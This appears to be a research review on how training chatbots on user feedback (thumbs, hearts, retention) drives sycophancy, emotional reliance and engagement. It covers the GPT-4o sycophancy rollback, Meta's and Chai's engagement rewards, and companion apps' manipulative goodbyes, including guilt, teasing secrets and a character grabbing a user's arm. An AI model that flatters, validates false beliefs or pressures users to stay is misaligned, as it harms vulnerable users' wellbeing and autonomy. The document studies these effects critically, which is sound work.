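When the effects were visible in the transcript, users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who had made a judgment or taken an action that went against their values gave far fewer. The low ratings in the second group aren't surprising, because the researchers identified those cases partly by expressions of regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message the user had sent, and people who express such regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

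Hindsight feedback helps when users have since learned that something went wrong. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, ratings fell after buyers learned that the television was wrong for them. A person who regrets sending a text message has learned something similar, but a person whom Claude has convinced of a surveillance plot may rate the conversation highly for as long as the belief lasts. Waiting a month for the rating would not help if nothing in that month corrected the belief.

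The high ratings are weaker evidence about preference tuning than they first appear, because they compare different people in different conversations. People who come to Claude for reassurance might rate it generously whatever it tells them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how these users would have rated a reply that pushed back. But they reasonably point out that the ratings should have been low if people had found such conversations obviously unpleasant.

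Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated data over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but this doesn't establish that their training was the cause, because the rise was gradual and signs of vulnerability among users increased too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of users who leave thumbs ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer reasons to complain about them, and personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings.

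### What a reward model prefers

Sharma and colleagues avoided comparing different people by testing a reward model on many replies to the same prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They then instructed a smaller model to answer each one in as validating and directive a way as possible, and kept the 360 prompts that most reliably produced such replies. They used these instructions only to select the prompts.

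Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They compared this with two artificial selectors, one that chose a disempowering reply whenever one was available and one that always avoided such replies.

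With the real reward model, the share of disempowering replies stayed close to where it started, however large N became. On average, the reward model did little to reduce these replies, but it also didn't cause the increase that the thumbs data might lead one to expect.

A simple calculation suggests that the test could have detected a fairly modest scoring advantage for disempowering replies. Suppose half the replies to a prompt are disempowering and the reward model scores them half a standard deviation higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 32 replies would be disempowering about 74% of the time instead of 50%. The average advantage, if there was one, was probably much smaller than half a standard deviation.

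An average near zero can include strong preferences on particular prompts. Sharma and colleagues show four pairs of replies in which the reward model favoured the reply their grader labelled disempowering.

| What the user wanted help with | Score of the "disempowering" reply | Score of the other reply |
|---|---|---|
| What to do first on an overwhelming day | 0.838 | −0.139 |
| A toddler's tantrum over the television | 1.246 | 0.559 |
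| A daughter's outburst during a divorce | 1.852 | 1.226 |
| Whether to send a roommate a message about late bills | 1.026 | 0.626 |

If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the first gap means raters would choose the directive reply about 73% of the time. That choice seems to do little harm. The user hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon, had a report due at five and had asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies advised eating and then returning to the report. The main difference was that one gave instructions, while the other ended by asking what sounded more doable. In the divorce example, the father wanted to know what to do that night, and the lower-scoring reply asked him what he would have needed at age eight. Many exhausted parents would be better off with the higher-scoring one.

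This problem affects the grader as well as the examples. Sharma and colleagues found that the grader sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, and sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". They caution that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. Random errors would not easily hide a large preference. If the grader got one reply in ten wrong, the 74% in the calculation would be measured as 69%. A consistent bias towards certain phrases is worse, because the test would then partly measure whether the reward model scores replies with those phrases higher.

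The prompts were also synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The replies came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already tuned. Best-of-N sampling shows how further selection would change that model's replies, but earlier training could already have made them more or less disempowering. Running the same test on replies from the model before any preference tuning would help show whether it did.

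### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback changing a deployed assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The company started releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer second post describes the mechanism. The update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy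 in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any change to the main signal. A user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. The main signal scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal gets a tenth of the total weight, the frank reply scores higher overall by 0.27 − 0.06 = 0.21. If it gets more than a third of the weight, the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

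The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat performance, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and released it.

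The A/B test had little chance of catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the thumbs ratings had just become part of the training reward. A model trained to please people in the moment will score well on measures of immediate approval. Similarly, people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic advice more highly even though it made them less willing to apologise.

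After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions. In its first post, OpenAI also promised to revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is good evidence that immediate feedback can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic. It doesn't settle the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a version of the update with only the thumbs signal removed. It also doesn't show that the model's behaviour did users lasting harm. The update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and some people may well have acted on its responses. But most users had it for only a few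 days, and neither post reports measuring how they were doing before or afterwards.

OpenAI relied on user preferences in more than this one GPT-4o update. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained the model on preference comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day, so the people who asked the questions also made the comparisons. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that used these signals heavily were hardly better at science or reasoning, but users liked them, so engineers kept using the signals in later updates despite warnings from some colleagues.

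Some users became very attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". These users had stayed with an old model after almost everyone else had moved on, and a group selected like that would probably include devoted users however OpenAI had trained the model. Their attachment therefore doesn't show that training on comparisons caused it.

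### How OpenAI now checks for emotional reliance

At the time of the sycophancy update, OpenAI had research on emotional reliance but didn't use it when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at about that time, which would make this around 1.2 million people.

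OpenAI retrained the model with help from clinicians. For example, if a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, the model should be friendly but encourage human contact. The company estimates that replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in real use. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. They didn't always agree on what a good reply was, with agreement ranging from 71% to 77% across the mental health topics.

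More recent tests use whole conversations. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), simulated users try to draw the model into unhealthy exchanges over many turns, and a grader checks every reply. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% from the version it replaced. OpenAI didn't consider this a significant decline. It also checked for undesirable replies on emotional reliance in experiments with real users and found no increase. The April 2025 A/B test had no such check for sycophancy.

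OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now states explicitly that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. For users under 18, the company also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on its emotional-reliance test for this age group.

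These measures make a repeat of April 2025 less likely, and they show that developers can counter the influence of users' ratings in training. However, they mostly apply to individual replies. A chatbot could follow the policy in every message and still become someone's main source of company because it is always available and pleasant to talk to. The 0.15% estimate comes closer to measuring what happens to users, and tracking it from one model to the next would be useful, but OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions and methods keep changing.

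### Training on what brings people back

OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction does not specify how to measure it. The easiest long-term signal to collect is whether users return.

Meta used return rates to choose a training signal for its Meta AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares how well several kinds of feedback from users' first day predicted whether they were still active one to two weeks later. Heart reactions were the strongest predictor. The odds of staying were 8% higher when the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Meta then trained a reward model to predict hearts, although users gave them to only about one message in a thousand.

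The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. They then assigned the versions to real users at random. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat, and helpfulness fell more with the weight of 0.3.

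This is cleaner evidence than the GPT-4o update, because only the weight on user feedback differed. It supports the same conclusion, that training on users' immediate reactions changes a chatbot's manner. People often left a heart to end a conversation warmly, and too much optimisation for hearts led the model to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

An older experiment also measured whether people formed a habit. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company trained reward models on users' behaviour instead of asking raters for comparisons. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button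 for a different one, and a third predicted both. The chatbot, a small model by today's standards, wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest reward-model score.

In an A/B test, Irvine and colleagues gave each group of new users one of these versions, or the same chatbot with no reward model, for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
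|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10% of users had returned on day 30 without a reward model, about 13% would have returned with the best one. (The paper's summary also mentions conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in its detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.)

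The app selected the best of four replies using signals it could collect within a conversation. This is a mild form of optimisation, but it still changed how many people were using the app a month later. The relative difference also grew with time, as one would expect if a slight advantage in each reply accumulates over many conversations. This is unusually direct evidence that choosing replies by immediate feedback can affect a long-term outcome, in this case habit.

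The second row of the table is the most interesting because selecting for accepted replies hardly lengthened conversations, yet brought back twice as many extra users as selecting for longer conversations did. Accepting a reply is an immediate judgment, fairly similar to a preference comparison. The extra users probably returned because the chatbot made fewer annoying mistakes, and a habit formed because something works may be perfectly healthy. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure wellbeing, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the extra users were better or worse off.

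A longer horizon would not by itself make training safer. Irvine and colleagues describe 30-day retention as the kind of overall measure that companies typically want to optimise, and they used it to evaluate their most promising reward models. A month is much longer than the period any preference comparison covers. But where the concern is that users form a habit, training on retention directly rewards that habit. Hindsight feedback avoids this only if somebody asks the user, or checks in some other way, whether the outcome was good.

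Asking for star ratings within the conversation didn't help Chai much. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained to avoid the lowest rating lengthened conversations by about 9%.

### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

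Rewarding longer conversations can penalize a polite goodbye. Chai's first labelling scheme counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote back and as unengaging if it was the last in the conversation. A goodbye is nearly always the last reply, so it would be labelled unengaging, while a reply that kept the user from leaving would be labelled engaging.

Many companion chatbots try to keep people from ending a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the chatbots' replies and classified any that used emotional pressure.

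They found such pressure in 59% of the answers on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It is a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a formal social purpose. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer, tempting the user with a secret or a photo, and describing the character physically holding the user back.

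To test whether manipulative farewells keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or continue. After the plain farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. The other four manipulative farewells had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the plain one.

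Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained part of the increase in messages that all the tactics produced. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who wrote back, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. After the chatbot described grabbing one user by the arm, the user asked, "Are you threatening me?" A system that scores a chatbot's messages by whether the user answers would give that message a good score.

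A measure of retention might detect some of this. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people say they were more likely to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. Raising curiosity provoked much less hostility, so training on return rates could remove the needy and coercive farewell messages but keep those that raise curiosity.

The audit can't establish where the tactics came from. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies build them in, because most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases and so gain from longer use. A developer can do that without any training, by adding a line to the chatbot's instructions. The behaviour could also come from fiction. Users write many of the characters on these apps, and a possessive boyfriend who grabs his partner's arm is a stock figure in romance stories. Chai's 2023 model was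 trained on novels because training on ordinary conversations made it dull.

The chatbots may instead have learned manipulative goodbyes from users' responses. Meta's affectionate sign-offs show that training on feedback can change how a chatbot says goodbye, although those sign-offs rewarded people for leaving happily and didn't ask them to stay. Chai's result counts slightly against this explanation, because Chai is the only one of the six companies known to have trained on conversation length, and it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes apart from Flourish. However, Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and the audit used different characters on different apps. A developer could settle the question for its own app fairly easily by sending the same characters the same goodbye messages with the reward model on and off.

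## Surveys over time and case reports

A company learns little from clicks and return visits about how its users' lives are going. Researchers can ask users directly, and they can look for change by asking the same people again later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters such as friends, romantic partners and mentors. About a year later they surveyed 439 of them again.

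### A year on Character.AI

The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they shared personal matters. They averaged the answers to six questions on life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support to get a wellbeing score. At follow-up, people also reported how much time they spent with others in person.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later, with 95% higher odds for each standard deviation of intensity. Higher initial intensity also predicted more use for companionship. But 108 of the 439 people, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots by the end of the year.

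At follow-up, people whose companionship use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.14 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more time with others was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of −0.02 for the path from companionship use through reduced contact to wellbeing. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th. The estimates for intensity and self-disclosure were also −0.02.

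Zhang and colleagues' estimates cast doubt on their conclusion that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. For companionship, the part of the link that runs through contact was −0.02, and the rest was −0.05. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that contact explains about 30% of the total. The −0.05 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it is zero.

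Timing is a bigger problem, because the path relies on chatbot use, contact and wellbeing reported in the same follow-up survey. As in the trial by Fang and colleagues, an event such as a breakup could have affected all three. Chatbot use at the start of the year had no significant direct link to wellbeing at the end once the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and use at the end. They also simulated people's use between the two surveys. The link between use and wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start.

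### The people who did not return

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They lost 63% of their sample by the second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the site. Of the roughly 480 who were still active, 92% completed the second survey.

Participants with higher wellbeing and more intensive use at the start were less likely to return for the later survey. Losing happy, heavy users could make heavy use look worse than it is. It also makes the fall in average life satisfaction between the surveys, from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, a poor measure of how individuals changed.

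The researchers used a correction named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning, using their original answers and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. They then converted that chance into

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z),

where φ is the height of the bell curve at z, Φ is the share of the curve below z, and z is chosen so that Φ(z) equals the person's chance of returning. For someone with an 80% chance, λ is 0.35. For someone with a 20% chance, it is 1.40.

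A person who returned despite being unlikely to may have a trait the survey didn't measure, such as a lot of free time. If that trait also affects wellbeing, wellbeing will tend to vary with λ. Including λ in the wellbeing equations lets the researchers attribute that variation to who returned instead of to the chatbot.

The correction is most convincing when it uses a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their wellbeing. Here that variable is the number of past Prolific tasks, which strongly predicted who returned. However, people who do many online surveys may also spend more time at home, so the correction probably removes only some of the bias.

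### When lonely people seek out chatbots

Even if no one dropped out of the sample, chatbot use could correlate with loneliness because lonely people look for company. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely adults and a tenth of the others use a chatbot for company. Of the 180 users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-users.

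The same numbers could appear if chatbots caused loneliness. If 180 people took up chatbots for reasons unrelated to loneliness, 22 of them were already lonely, and chatbots made another 78 lonely, a single survey would again show 100 lonely people among 180 users. A single survey could also hide a benefit, because if chatbots had relieved the loneliness of 20 of the 100 lonely users in the original example, 44% of users would still be lonely, a far higher share than among non-users.

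This matters for a widely reported survey by the same Stanford-led group. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. The researchers recruited them the same way as the panel, so the two samples probably overlap, and their results shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

People who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower wellbeing than other users with similar intensity of use. The gap (−0.48) was about as large as the gap between single people and people in relationships (−0.47). Companionship users also tended to have fewer friends and relatives they could confide in, as one would expect if isolation leads people to chatbots. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* examines whether depression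 leads students to seek an AI companion, with loneliness as a possible step between the two.

The finding about self-disclosure is less secure. Among people who shared personal matters with chatbots to an average degree, those who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.28 lower on wellbeing. The gap was 0.66 at one standard deviation above average disclosure and vanished at one standard deviation below. But only 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason. The researchers also identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, which put about half the sample in that group. With this measure, disclosure made no significant difference.

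Participants also donated chat histories. In the most revealing conversations, common subjects were emotional distress (61%), suicidal thoughts (18%) and substance use (18%). People with such problems have more to disclose and lower wellbeing to begin with. Diyi Yang, who leads the lab, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". But a survey taken once can't show that anyone became lonelier, and the paper acknowledges that causation could run the other way.

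Following people over time lets researchers check whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. In any one survey, 26% to 30% reported using chatbots socially, for example for conversation or advice about life decisions.

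People who reported more emotional isolation on a single question tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to report more isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

One possible explanation is that a single question measures isolation only roughly. Two people may give the same answer although one is lonelier, and the lonelier person may be more likely both to turn to a chatbot and to report isolation next time. Adjusting for the first answer wouldn't remove this difference, so some of the effect of loneliness on chatbot use could be mistaken for harm from chatbots. A broader measure should reduce this problem, but Folk and Dunn also describe theirs as more stable, and it might be slow to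 register a real change. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots held on both measures, so it is stronger than their evidence that chatbots increase loneliness.

### A small group of emotional users

Surveys of companion-app users may give a misleading impression of chatbot use in general. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and MIT, analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. A language model, rather than a person, read each conversation and answered questions about it, such as whether the user sought support or ChatGPT used a pet name. The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample with people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day.

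Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never had conversations with any given sign of emotional involvement. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over three months, emotional involvement stayed level or fell for most heavy users but rose for a minority. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the increases.

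They also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up, so the exact proportions may not hold for all voice users.

A concentration like this makes harm easy to miss. If a new version of a chatbot lowered wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations in the most emotionally involved tenth of its users and didn't affect anyone else, average wellbeing would fall by only 0.02. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation, where a tuned chatbot gave harmful encouragement almost only to a vulnerable 2% of users.

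### Relief from loneliness

Many people say chatbots make them less lonely. Users in *The Rise of AI Companions* described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, but also excessive use and withdrawal from other people. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the psychology journalist Dolan (2026) cites a survey of students who used Replika. Ninety percent of the students reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot.

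Interviews give more detail about how chatbots might help. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots as companions, reports that people use them to vent about small things, practise conversation and cope with stress. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes a study by Skjuve and colleagues that followed users of a social chatbot over time. The users came to trust the chatbot more, disclosed more to it, and felt that it knew them as individuals. Someone with nobody to talk to at night may value this a great deal, even if it never leads to a friendship with a person.

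There is also statistical evidence of benefit. A large study of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, found that people who used AI companions had higher wellbeing, especially if they were very lonely. The usual form of reverse causation can't easily explain this, since it would make users look worse off. But the result could reflect a different kind of selection, if the lonely people who try something new are those with more energy or hope. In the Character.AI survey, more intensive use was also associated with higher wellbeing once the researchers separated intensity from companionship. However, their intensity scale included pride in using chatbots, so it may partly have measured how happy people were with their use.

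Reports of relief are subject to survivorship bias, because people who found a companion chatbot useless have mostly left by the time researchers look for users to interview. Relief may also be real but brief. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study covering two years which suggests that companions can comfort people in the short term but draw them away from important relationships. In the French trial described by Osmonbekov, people enjoyed their daily conversations but ended the month lonelier.

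Benefit and harm could both be common, in different people or even in the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes two opposing effects on loneliness. A chatbot's reassurance may reduce it directly, but getting used to undemanding company may increase it by making conversations with people more uncomfortable. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), researchers interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots and concluded that the same system intensified whatever emotional state a person was already in, with good, neutral or bad results. That is plausible, but interviews can't show how these people would have fared without the chatbot.

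### Grief for a changed companion

Some users grieve when a companion chatbot changes or disappears. After Replika removed erotic role play from its app, researchers studied users' reactions on Reddit. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, users expressed grief, anger, distress and a sense of loss.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how users of companion apps reacted to updates, content filters, lost memories and shutdowns. Users described crying, insomnia and feeling that they were talking to a stranger, and some accused the developer of murder. Some exported their old conversations and tried to recreate the companion on another service. Others uninstalled the app or began to spend more time with people.

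These accounts appear sincere, but they come largely from interviews and online forums, where the most upset users are the most likely to speak. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues note that most of the reports of anxiety and withdrawal were not based on clinical diagnoses. They searched only for open-access papers, so they may have missed relevant work.

Distress when a chatbot is unavailable is part of the definition of dependence, but people are also distressed when they lose things they value but don't depend on. A person who cries when a favourite café closes may have had a healthy habit. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know whether users had struggled to cut down before the chatbot became unavailable, and how they were doing several months later.

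The grief does show that changing a chatbot's personality can hurt people who are attached to it, even when the change is meant to protect users. Some users reacted similarly when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Such grief also creates a problem for preference tuning. If a developer makes a chatbot less relationship-seeking, attached users may rate the new version badly for weeks. Training on those ratings would push the chatbot back towards its old behaviour, regardless of which version was better for users in the long run.

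### The states' suits against OpenAI

Some reports describe much worse outcomes than grief. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), Tech Policy Press reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

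These are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

If the states prove their claims, transcripts could show that ChatGPT gave particular people dangerous replies, but not how often this happens or whether ChatGPT raises the overall rate of suicide or violence. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some will come to serious harm in any week whatever it does, and lawyers select the cases in which it seems most at fault.

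Researchers can't tell from a dangerous reply which part of training produced it, just as they can't from a companion app's manipulative goodbye. Internal documents could be more informative than the transcripts. If the lawsuits uncover records of how OpenAI weighed user approval against safety warnings, those records may provide evidence about preference tuning that outside researchers can't otherwise get.

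### Attachment, dependence and addiction

News reports often describe people's ties to chatbots as attachment or addiction. In a 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined whether existing research justifies those words. According to Dolan, they selected 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 and checked what each had measured against strict psychological definitions.

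In attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when upset, gains confidence to explore from them, and feels distress when separated. Problematic use, by contrast, requires loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite conflict and real harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening might meet none of the criteria for problematic use. The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies showed meaningful bonds but did not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

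This doesn't show that chatbot addiction is impossible or even rare, because researchers can't tell whether participants lost control if they never asked about it. The review also describes its selection as non-exhaustive, and the records of its original searches were no longer available. Several of the technologies it covers, such as scripted chatbots and animal-like care robots, have little in common with current chat models.

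By the same standard, two newer results do not amount to addiction. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots increased separation distress, which is one of the four signs of attachment. The Character.AI panel measured whether people felt out of touch without their chatbots, but its questions about use did not cover failed attempts to stop.

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study of Reddit posts by people who considered themselves addicted. The researchers checked the posts against six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Some people reported that they could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or had seen their work or relationships suffer,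 and one reported chest pain when not chatting.

Posts like these show that some people have this experience, but not how common it is, because the researchers looked for people who already called themselves addicted. The pattern of endless questions is especially relevant to ordinary assistants because it can occur without a romantic character or simulated affection. A chatbot might encourage it just by answering every question well and then offering to say more.

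### Connecting later outcomes to tuning

Participants in the Character.AI panel all used the same app, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't see when the company changed its models or moderation rules. Differences in use therefore mainly reflected differences between people and the characters they chose. Folk and Dunn asked about social use of chatbots in general. Even if either study had proved that chatbot use causes loneliness, a model without preference tuning might also have caused it by being available at all hours.

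Comparing users of different products wouldn't solve this. People who want a romantic partner choose different apps from people who want help with a spreadsheet, and the apps also differ in price, memory and design. Researchers could learn more from a model update if they were already surveying users when it happened. Suppose that average loneliness rises by 0.10 standard deviations among users of a chatbot that has just changed, and by 0.04 among users of one that has not. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the update caused the 0.06 difference. But an update usually changes several things at once, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did, so this would measure their combined effect.

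A developer could isolate the effect of tuning by running a randomised test like Meta's test of heart reactions and also surveying the same users six months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in wellbeing as small as 0.02 standard deviations, it would need survey answers from about 39,000 people in each group. A survey of that size is far beyond most university budgets, but it would need only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users.
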